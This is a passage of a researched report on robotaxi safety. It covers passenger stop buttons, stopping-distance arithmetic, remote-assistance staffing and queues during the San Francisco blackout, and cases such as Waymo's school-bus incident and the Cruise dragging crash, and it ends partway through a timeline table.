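The riders worried mainly about vehicles cutting in, turns close to other traffic, and pedestrians. Their anxiety was often higher at low speeds, and highest in an alley where the car was moving very slowly. A person was driving the whole time, so stopping at most of these moments would probably have prevented nothing. If riders pressed a stop button whenever they felt this anxious, many stops would be unnecessary.

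In the first round of the test, the screen showed a warning of an accident ahead and two buttons, one to stop the car and one to call the control room. Two-thirds of the men pressed the stop button and the rest pressed nothing, while all the women tried to call the control room. The researchers interpreted this as a difference between the sexes, but only about seven men took part in the study. One participant waited because they didn't know how to respond. The test didn't measure whether pressing a button would have prevented a collision.

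### How far the car travels before it stops

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h), or 13.4 metres per second, towards something its software has missed. Assume that the rider needs 2.5 seconds to notice the danger and press the button, in which time the car covers 33.5 metres. Assume also that the button makes the car brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

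13.4² ÷ (2 × 8) = 11.2 metres

The car therefore needs about 45 metres in all. If the ADS had detected the same hazard and reacted in 0.3 seconds, which is also an assumption, it would have needed about 15 metres. The gap widens with speed:

| Speed | Distance to stop if a rider presses | Distance to stop if the ADS reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 20 m | 5 m |
| 30 mph | 45 m | 15 m |
| 45 mph | 76 m | 31 m |
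| 65 mph | 125 m | 61 m |

A rider would probably need more than 2.5 seconds to press the button. Drivers in experiments took slightly longer than that on average to take over, and they had the controls in front of them. A rider may be reading, or may not know where the button is. The car travels another 13 metres for each extra second the rider takes.

The button itself need not add much delay. *Development of an Autonomous Driving Vehicle for Garbage Collection in Residential Areas* describes a test of four emergency stop buttons on an automated vehicle. Pressing a button sent the stop signal immediately, and the vehicle braked as hard as it could. However, the 45-metre figure applies only to a button that makes the vehicle brake at once, not to a "pull over" button.

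The rider also has to judge whether the car is about to stop by itself. At 30 mph, a car that brakes fairly gently, at 3 metres per second squared, starts to slow about 30 metres before an obstacle. If the rider waits until then to see whether it brakes, the car would cover 33.5 metres before they could press the button, so it hits the obstacle at full speed. To be in time, the rider has to press before a properly working car would start to brake, so some needless stops are unavoidable.

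A late press can still make a crash less severe. If the obstacle is 40 metres away when the rider starts to react, the car hits it at a little under 20 mph instead of 30, which could matter a great deal to a pedestrian. But this only happens within a range of obstacle distances about 11 metres wide.

### Which hazards leave time for a press?

In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had stepped into the road from behind a tall SUV. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Slowing that much would take about 0.6 seconds at 8 metres per second squared. A passenger who began reacting when the child appeared would have pressed the button after the impact. Waymo estimated from its modelling that even a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at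 about 14 mph. The company later reported that the child had minor injuries.

Floodwater, a closed road or a fire ahead may be visible for much longer. A rider at 30 mph who sees water across the road 100 metres ahead has more than six seconds to press the button.

Driverless cars do make mistakes of this kind. In April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected floodwater that might have been too deep, slowed down but kept going, and ended up in a waterway, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1544*. A passenger would probably have had time to stop it. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Zoox recalled its cars in July 2026 after one drove into an active emergency scene because the software had failed to identify smoke.

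A stop button may not help even if the passenger has time to press it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that a Waymo car drove its passenger into a flooded road at normal speed, then jerked and stopped for five to ten minutes. About 15 minutes earlier, the same car had tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out. If the passenger had asked the car to pull over, the same software would presumably have chosen where to stop.

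When another rider filmed a Waymo driving through high water, a viewer told her to press the emergency button, according to Motor1. The button would only have called Waymo's staff, and the car would have kept moving while she waited for an answer.

In May 2026, a Waymo "freaked out" on a closed stretch of freeway and sped up among construction trucks while police chased it, according to a passenger's post quoted by The Next Web. Waymo did not comment. If the account is right, the passenger had plenty of time to press a stop button, though stopping among the moving trucks would also have been risky.

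A stop button is most useful when the software persists in a mistake that an untrained passenger can see. Nobody has published an estimate of how many crashes involve such a mistake.

### How many needless stops for each crash prevented?

Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to The Next Web. Suppose that every car had a stop button, and make three guesses:

- Riders press it needlessly once in every 1,000 rides.
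- One ride in a million is heading for a crash that a timely press would prevent.
- Riders press in time in half of those cases.

With 500,000 rides a week, riders would make 500 needless stops a week, and there would be an average of one preventable crash every two weeks. The button would prevent half of those crashes, which is one every four weeks, or one for every 2,000 needless stops.

In general, if *f* is the share of rides with a needless press, *p* the share with a preventable crash and *c* the share of those crashes that riders catch, the number of needless stops for each crash prevented is

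*f* ÷ (*p* × *c*)

The number of rides cancels out, so the ratio stays the same as the fleet grows. It does change with the guesses:

| Change to one guess | Needless stops per crash prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| Needless press once in 100 rides | 20,000 |
| Needless press once in 10,000 rides | 200 |
| Preventable crash once in 100,000 rides | 200 |
| Preventable crash once in 10 million rides | 20,000 |
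| Riders catch one crash in ten | 10,000 |
| Riders catch every crash | 1,000 |

Even perfect riders would only halve the original figure. The other two guesses matter more because either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

If each of the 2,000 needless stops has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a crash, the button causes more crashes than it prevents. The best available evidence comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigated Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) counts 7,632 times that the software braked hard and 10 crashes to which Cruise's cars contributed, four of which injured someone. That is one crash for every 763 hard stops. At the same rate, 2,000 needless stops would cause between two and three crashes.

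This probably overstates the danger of a well-designed button. NHTSA counted stops by how hard the car braked, regardless of whether braking was appropriate, and a controlled stop ordered by a passenger could be gentler. If such a stop carried a tenth of the risk, the button would cause about one crash for every four it prevented. The crashes may also differ in severity, since being swept into a river is much worse than denting a bumper.

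A cover over the button would prevent some needless presses, but if lifting it takes half a second, a car going 30 mph travels almost 7 metres further before it begins to brake.

### What hard braking does to the people inside

Hard braking can injure passengers even if nothing hits the car. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that in 2026 TechCrunch obtained records from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, showing at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025. Sudden braking and swerving caused the injuries, which included whiplash and sprains.

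Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries for 2025, mostly from hard braking, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. SlashGear also describes a driver who was hurt and took 175 days off after a Waymo braked hard for children in its path, although the car may well have been right to brake.

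These figures can't show the risk per ride, because the reports don't give the hours or miles driven. Test drivers spend far longer in the cars than passengers do, and the cars they test may run unfinished software. But the records cover only workers, so any injuries to passengers are missing. Zoox says it has fixed the defect behind a 2025 recall over abrupt braking, but its test drivers told TechCrunch that the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

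A sudden stop can throw a passenger from their seat even at low speed. On 20 February 2020, a self-driving shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, built by the French company EasyMile, stopped suddenly from 7.1 mph and a passenger slipped to the floor. Smart Columbus (2020), the city programme behind the shuttle, traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering. Braking at 8 metres per second squared would stop a vehicle from that speed in about 60 centimetres, too quickly for a seated passenger to brace.

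EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" and said that trains and trams sometimes brake more abruptly, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). The fall led to the suspension of 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 US cities. NHTSA wanted seat belts and better instructions for passengers before the shuttles could return. Smart Columbus said its own adjustments would make sudden stops rarer but not eliminate them.

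Robotaxi riders usually have seat belts, but someone who has undone theirs to help a sick companion is likely both to press the button and to fall when the car brakes. A gentler stop would protect them, but braking at 3 metres per second squared would increase the stopping distance at 30 mph from 45 metres to about 63, making the car less likely to stop before the hazard.

### The shuttle that had already stopped

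A person aboard an autonomous shuttle in Las Vegas pressed an emergency stop just before a collision, but it made no difference. NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* describes the crash, which happened on 8 November 2017, the shuttle's first day of carrying the public. The shuttle, a Navya Arma, was carrying seven passengers and an attendant and had no steering wheel or pedals.

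A delivery lorry was reversing into an alley ahead. The shuttle's sensors detected it at 45 metres, and the shuttle began to slow at 30 metres because its software was programmed to stop 3 metres from any obstacle. The software had almost stopped the shuttle, which was 3.1 metres from the lorry and moving at about half a mile an hour, when the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. The button cut the motor, applied the brakes and switched on the hazard lights.

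The lorry kept coming, although the attendant and passengers waved and the attendant hit the window with his palm. One passenger said that the lorry driver couldn't see them. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the lorry's front tyre struck it, causing minor damage but no injuries.

The lorry driver had seen the shuttle and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. He then looked the other way, towards a pedestrian in the alley, and hit the shuttle as he turned his attention back to that side.

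Eleven seconds is more than four times the 2.5 seconds in the timing calculation, so the attendant had time to act but lacked the right control. Sounding a horn might have alerted the lorry driver, and reversing might have got the shuttle out of the way. Both actions required a hand-held controller, which was stowed in a compartment at one end of the shuttle. The attendant told investigators that he had thought about switching to manual control but had very little time. He also said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which was consistent with the operating company's policy.

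The NTSB said the probable cause was that the lorry driver reversed and expected the shuttle to stop far enough away. It added that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. Keolis, which ran the shuttle, then told attendants to keep the controller within reach throughout each trip.

A paying passenger in a robotaxi would have been worse off than the attendant, with no controller to fetch. The Seoul participants noticed a similar lack of control when they couldn't warn a pedestrian or another driver, which made them anxious and embarrassed. After the researchers added a horn button, participants ranked it second among the functions a robotaxi needs. Letting any passenger sound the horn would invite misuse too, but that would be much less dangerous than needless stops.

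### Emergencies and reassurance

The case for a stop button is stronger if it doesn't depend on preventing crashes. A rider has good reason to stop the car if the cabin is filling with smoke or they are about to vomit, but the calculation above would count either press as needless.

Stopping early would only have delayed a woman who gave birth in a Waymo on her way to hospital in San Francisco in December 2025. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant called her and then contacted 911, Transport Topics reports. The most common problem may be passengers who fall asleep and can't press a stop button. Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% of such calls ended with a trip to hospital.

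Reassurance is the benefit with the most direct evidence. Yoo and colleagues added a stop button in the second round of their test, and participants rated it above 5 out of 7 for relieving anxiety. However, only seven people took part in that round, and several other features were introduced at the same time. Some of the researchers also had funding from Hyundai. In a larger Berlin study, *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, 119 participants rode in a shuttle with a hidden steward on board. Pressing the emergency button was one of the things they associated with feeling safe.

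A button may also keep people from doing something more dangerous. When the Seoul researchers asked what people would do if the car behaved abnormally, 41% of the answers involved contacting the control room and 38% involved forcing the car to stop. One participant planned to jump out if it kept driving. Even a slow, imperfect stop would be much safer for that person than having no way to stop the car.

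The AVSC presents emergency controls partly as a way to build confidence in driverless cars, which could reduce crashes indirectly. Engadget cites a finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, that Waymo's cars had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. If a stop button makes someone comfortable enough to take a robotaxi instead of driving home tired, it may prevent a crash even if nobody presses it. Nobody has measured how many people would make that choice because of a button.

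## What do remote helpers do for driverless cars, and does it make them safer?

Remote helpers mostly answer queries that cars send when their software can't confidently choose how to proceed. Their answers get stuck cars moving again, and remote staff also talk to riders and call the emergency services. No published figures show whether this help makes the cars safer, and in at least one case a helper's wrong answer led a car to break the law.

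Much of what the public knows about the job comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Aurora runs driverless lorries, and *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole duration, whereas Waymo's agents do not continuously watch any car.

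### From the car's question to its decision

Suppose an obstacle blocks a Waymo's lane. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software may request help even if it could confidently proceed without it. Waymo's system sends the request to an available agent who is qualified to handle that type of question. The agent reviews the scene and answers, perhaps by suggesting a path around the obstacle. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors currently detect, then follows it, waits before following it, or rejects it. The agent then waits for the next request, which may come from any car in the fleet.

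The exchange takes seconds on average, and the ADS keeps control of the car throughout. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before an agent replies. In one of the company's videos, an agent suggests a path, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that path.

This is the "human on call" arrangement, and its usual weakness is that nobody watches for mistakes the software doesn't detect. Zoox's staff do monitor its fleet, but the company says they are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request for help.

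In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had stepped out from behind an SUV. The car braked by itself, as there was no time to ask a remote agent for help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that an agent in Novi, Michigan, then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

### Approving, advising and driving

The seven companies give their remote staff different powers. At May Mobility, staff can suggest a move, or approve one the car proposes that might go beyond the driving behaviour the company has approved in advance. A person is in the loop for that one move, but the software can still reject, adjust or delay it after the person approves it, because the street may have changed. Motional's cars stop and send a proposed plan to an agent, who can approve it or replace it with another, such as two lane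 changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area.

Aurora's remote staff can only advise its lorries, which have to be safe even if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waiting in the lane for an answer, as a taxi might on a quiet street, would be far more dangerous at freeway speed. Aurora also argues that this design is more secure, because if its own staff can't steer a lorry from a distance, a hacker can't either.

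Tesla is the exception. Its staff can give advice, change the car's path or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, and as a last resort they can drive it. They can take control only when the car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less, and the software limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving lets a car stuck in a bad place get out of the way at once, without waiting for a firefighter or a Tesla employee to reach it.

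The table combines information from the companies' letters with the delays they reported to Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, which appear in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Can they drive the car? | One-way delay in the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | No, but a tool can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 milliseconds (US staff), 250 (staff abroad) |
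| May Mobility | Suggest moves, approve the car's proposals | No | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another | No | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | 200 milliseconds |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No | Not given |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car | Yes, up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not given |

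Waymo has a tool that lets a remote agent move the car forward at 2 mph at a fixed steering angle, which makes it hard to say whether the agent is helping the car or driving it. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### When the remote person drives

Tesla's remote drivers have had at least three crashes. In July 2025 a safety monitor in Austin asked for help, and a remote driver accelerated to 8 mph and drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence, according to ArenaEV. In January 2026 another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car was carrying passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In May 2026 a car in Houston had stopped in a dead-end street and needed help to get out. The remote driver drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote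 operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

The first two crashes in which remote staff played a part became public only when Tesla stopped withholding its crash descriptions. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that the automation was not at fault in most of the 17. In its March 2026 letter to Markey, Tesla did not answer the question about crashes involving remote staff, although both had already happened.

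We can't calculate a crash rate from the three crashes because Tesla hasn't said how often its staff drive the cars. Staff take over only after everything else has failed, so they get the hardest cases. The speed limit probably kept the damage small. But the number of cars that might need their help has grown quickly. KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla had 42 driverless cars registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November.

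There is still a serious case for remote driving. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) examines incidents in which driverless cars stopped and could not continue. In many of them, police or firefighters had to get remote help for the car or disable its self-driving system by hand. The paper argues that better remote assistance and remote driving could free these responders for more urgent work. A fire crew would probably accept some risk of the car hitting a fence if remote driving got it out of their way.

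### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents are in Arizona and Michigan, and half are in the Philippines. The team that deals with crashes and the police is entirely in the US.

The fleet has grown since then. Waymo's November 2026 recall covered about 4,500 cars, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). If the number of agents had stayed the same, there would now be about 64 cars per agent, but Waymo may well have hired more.

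One agent can help dozens of cars only if the cars seldom need help at the same time. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number would mislead because its software resolves most requests itself. May Mobility also thought the number could mislead, since companies don't count requests in a standard way. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. That suggests its software has become better at getting round obstacles, but it doesn't show how much help the cars need in total.

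Waymo's staffing figures are also of little use in estimating how often its cars request help. With 70 agents on duty at all times, the staff work a total of 11,760 hours a week. If each request took 20 seconds, which is a guess, they could answer about 2.1 million requests a week, or roughly five for each of the 400,000 rides Waymo was then providing. The actual number of requests could be anywhere from almost none to about five per ride.

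Markey's office pays more attention to latency, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the helper. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and points out that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The distinction matters because a remote driver steers by a delayed picture. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which is far enough to hit a fence. Tesla is the only company that lets its staff drive remotely, and it gave no latency figure.

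In remote assistance, the network causes less of the delay than the human agent's response time. At 30 mph, a car travels about 3 metres in the 250 milliseconds a signal takes to reach Waymo's staff abroad. If the agent then needs five seconds to understand the scene and reply, the car travels another 67 metres. Moving every agent to the US would save a tenth of a second each way, but making the software's questions clearer might save more.

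### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the events.

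Three cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo, still stationary, sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car went past, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The software stopped and requested help when it was uncertain, as its designers intended. The helper made the mistake, and the car acted on it. Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but that safeguard depends on the car having better information than the helper. If a helper suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it, the car can use that information to reject the suggestion. In this case, the software requested help because it was uncertain about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting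 the answer.

Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The lack of a licence seems unlikely to be the problem, because the agent was in Michigan and Waymo's agents without US licences work abroad. A normal delay of 150 milliseconds wouldn't explain it either, since the bus and the car were both stationary. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too quickly. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the cause.

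Waymo's problems with school buses went beyond the helper. Austin's school district had reported several cases of Waymos passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and the company had already recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the district asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours and that the company refused. Koopman expects the final NTSB report to take one to two years.

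One remedy would be to require a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, because a needless wait does far less harm than a wrong "No". But this would double the number of answers such questions need, and Waymo's agents had already run short of time three weeks earlier.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send a request to a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait at the junction until they get an answer.

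Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation caused a backlog and slow replies. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. A car that waits is usually safe, and the arrangement had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time many cars waited at once on streets that were already jammed.

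At first Waymo would not tell California's regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the figures in a filing. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that Waymo logged as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

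KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a report by the county's transport authority (SFCTA, 2026) both misreport the larger number as about 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo was counting stops, and the same car could stop more than once. Waymo also says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

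| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 5 pm | Requests to Waymo's agents rise well above the usual level |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire engine and is still on hold ten minutes later |
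| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time |

The backlog doesn't explain everything. A Waymo was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 pm, well before requests surged, although Waymo told the regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in those first hours. The phone line for emergency crews also failed. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, probably mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

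The average time a car waited for an agent is unknown. A stop counts only if it lasts at least two minutes, and Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the cars had blocked traffic. The longest recorded delays were about 40 minutes, for the ambulance and a public transport vehicle stuck behind Waymos. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that it knew of two that emergency crews had moved, but the city has records of at least four such incidents.

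Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That seems mostly right, because the power had been out for hours before Waymo suspended the service, and a manager who saw the requests climbing could have suspended it earlier. More agents might not have cleared the streets anyway. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some robotaxis were blocking others, and an agent can't get a car moving if another is stopped in front of it.

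### How a queue builds up

A simple calculation shows how quickly agents can fall behind. The numbers are illustrative, apart from Waymo's 70 agents. If an agent needs 20 seconds for each request, 70 agents can answer

70 × 180 = 12,600 requests an hour

If 1,000 cars each send a request every two minutes, they send

1,000 × 30 = 30,000 requests an hour

The agents could answer only 42% of the requests. In practice the queue would not grow forever, because a car waiting at one junction can't reach the next one and send another request. If each car drives for two minutes after an answer before it needs another, the agents, who together answer 3.5 requests a second, take 286 seconds to get through all 1,000 cars. Each car spends 120 of those seconds driving and the other 166 waiting, so about 580 cars are stationary at any moment.

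With up to 490 cars, the same agents could keep pace, and each car would wait only the 20 seconds it takes to answer. Longer waits would therefore appear quite suddenly as more cars needed help, and good performance during small power cuts would give little warning of them.

| Situation | How long a car waits for each answer |
|---|---|
| 490 cars, 70 agents | 20 seconds |
| 1,000 cars, 70 agents | 2 minutes 46 seconds |
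| 1,000 cars, 140 agents | 23 seconds |
| 1,000 cars, 70 agents, half as many questions per minute of driving | 46 seconds |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that requests arrive evenly and that no agent is busy with a car in another city. They still show two ways to shorten the queue, and Waymo says it has used both. It has added staff for major incidents, though its representatives would not tell the supervisors how many. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests.

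The second change removes some human checks. Little is lost if the agents almost always answered "yes, go" at dark junctions. But the rare "no" may have prevented a crash, and Waymo hasn't published how often agents said no.

A company can also decide which cars to help first, as Waymo now does with operational problems. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes research on software that identifies which cars in a fleet are likely to need an operator and gives the operator a quick summary of the situation. Such a system could put a car that is blocking an ambulance ahead of one in an empty side street. It would not add capacity, so the other cars would wait longer.

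### Riders who won't wake up

Remote staff also look after passengers, but they can't do everything a taxi driver can. When a rider falls asleep, staff can speak through the car's loudspeakers and look through its cameras, but they can't shake the rider's shoulder. If the rider doesn't respond, company rules often require staff to call 911.

The *Los Angeles Times* article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* describes Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep on a six-minute trip and woke nearly an hour after it had ended, when firefighters opened the door. A remote assistant had tried repeatedly to wake him. Dispatchers in Austin treat a call about an unresponsive passenger as a possible heart attack if the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. The city's 99 calls therefore took up many emergency staff, although few led to a trip to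 hospital. Officials in Austin said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025.

Even those few hospital trips may justify the rule, since a driver who assumed that every slumped passenger was asleep would sometimes let one die. But the city pays for the emergency visits that the company requests. A sensor that showed whether the rider was breathing could prevent many of these visits. Kasendar said the experience made him more likely to use Waymo.

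### Is Markey right to worry?

The companies' main reply to Markey is that remote assistance plays no part in avoiding collisions. They say the car brakes and steers for itself, so a slow or absent helper shouldn't cause a crash. The standard definition of remote assistance partly supports them. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes it as saying that remote assistance exists to "facilitate trip continuation" when the automated driving system meets a situation it can't manage. But the paper also argues that such a situation could itself carry an unreasonable risk.

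This reply answers Markey's worries about latency fairly well, except at Tesla. It also weakens the objection to staff in the Philippines, although local knowledge could still matter for questions about American road signs or school buses. Markey's office says that because the cars pull over when the connection fails, they must depend on their helpers. If it has somewhere safe to stop, a car that can pull over unaided needs helpers to finish the trip but not to avoid a crash.

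The reply doesn't cover wrong answers from helpers. A helper who is never asked to prevent a collision can still make one more likely, as the agent in Austin did by sending a car past a bus that was loading children. The car would presumably have braked for a child it detected, but the law requires drivers to stop so that nobody has to rely on that. Slow answers can also do harm, even if the waiting car hits nothing, because the car can delay an ambulance and harm the patient inside.

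Senator Markey's strongest objection is to the secrecy. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that he has asked NHTSA to investigate and is drafting legislation. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, also saw the blackout as evidence that remote assistance needs regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

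To judge whether helpers improve safety, it would be useful to know how often an answer changes what the car does, and how often that answer is wrong. The number of requests alone would not show this, because a cautious company's cars might request help more often than a reckless company's. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, checked Waymo's training and procedures in 2025 and confirmed that they followed the industry's guidelines, but Waymo's letter gives no error rate. Waymo probably has the data to calculate one, since it scores its agents on correctness as well as speed.

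## When is stopping the dangerous choice?

Stopping is the more dangerous choice when it leaves the car somewhere worse than the road ahead, such as the fast lane of a motorway, a smoky tunnel or the path of an ambulance. But moving again can do more harm than staying put. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi hit a woman and stopped, then set off again to clear the lane and dragged her along the road.

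The term "minimal risk condition" makes the choice sound easier than it is. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the stop has to reduce the risk of a crash but need not carry the lowest risk available. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* adds that a car can't minimise risk without examining its surroundings. A car that brakes wherever it is would need luck to end up somewhere safe.

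### Choosing where to stop

An automated driving system that can't continue normally first has to determine how well it can still drive. The robotaxi company Cruise ranked faults on a five-state scale, which appears in its *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024).

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minor fault that creates no hazard | Carries on for the rest of the shift |
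| 2 | A fault in a safety system that the car can tolerate | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually while steering away from high-risk places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

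The worse the fault, the less distance the car may cover, so the most badly damaged cars are the most likely to stop in traffic.

The danger of stopping depends as much on the road as on the fault. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare stops in a lane and on the shoulder, on motorways and on slower roads. They consider a lane stop on a motorway the most urgent case, because other traffic is moving so much faster than the stopped car. A driver who notices a stopped car 150 metres ahead has about 5 seconds to react at 110 km/h and about 11 seconds at 50 km/h. Without braking, a car travelling at 110 km/h hits with nearly five times the energy it would have at 50 km/h. Drivers on city streets are also more used to stationary vehicles ahead.

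On city streets, the stopped car may do more harm to people waiting for help elsewhere. *When Stopping Fails* reports that after a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until responders steered the robotaxi out of the way by hand. It hit nobody, so a count of crashes would not include the incident.

What should happen next depends on why the car stopped. If it stopped on the shoulder because of heavy rain and the rain has passed, it may be able to continue, though joining motorway traffic from a standstill could be riskier than waiting. If a part has failed, a remote operator may have to choose between leaving the car where it is and letting it limp to an exit. Kröger and Brettin warn that the operator's connection could drop halfway, the faulty car could swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who expect a stationary car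 to stay put could be surprised when it moves.

This analysis covers private cars and ranks the options by judgement rather than crash data. The researchers collected nearly 30 reasons for an emergency stop and worked through five of them in detail, in two sessions with at most eight participants. Even so, they found cases in which the operator has no acceptable option. They suggest that a car perhaps shouldn't use a road if an emergency stop there would leave it in unacceptable danger. This principle is sensible, but it could rule out many bridges, tunnels and motorways without a shoulder.

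### The robotaxi that stopped and then moved

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the robotaxi braked but hit her, stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

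Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to look for the technical causes. The timings below come from Exponent's work, and some rely on Koopman's reconstruction of it.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h |
| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane |
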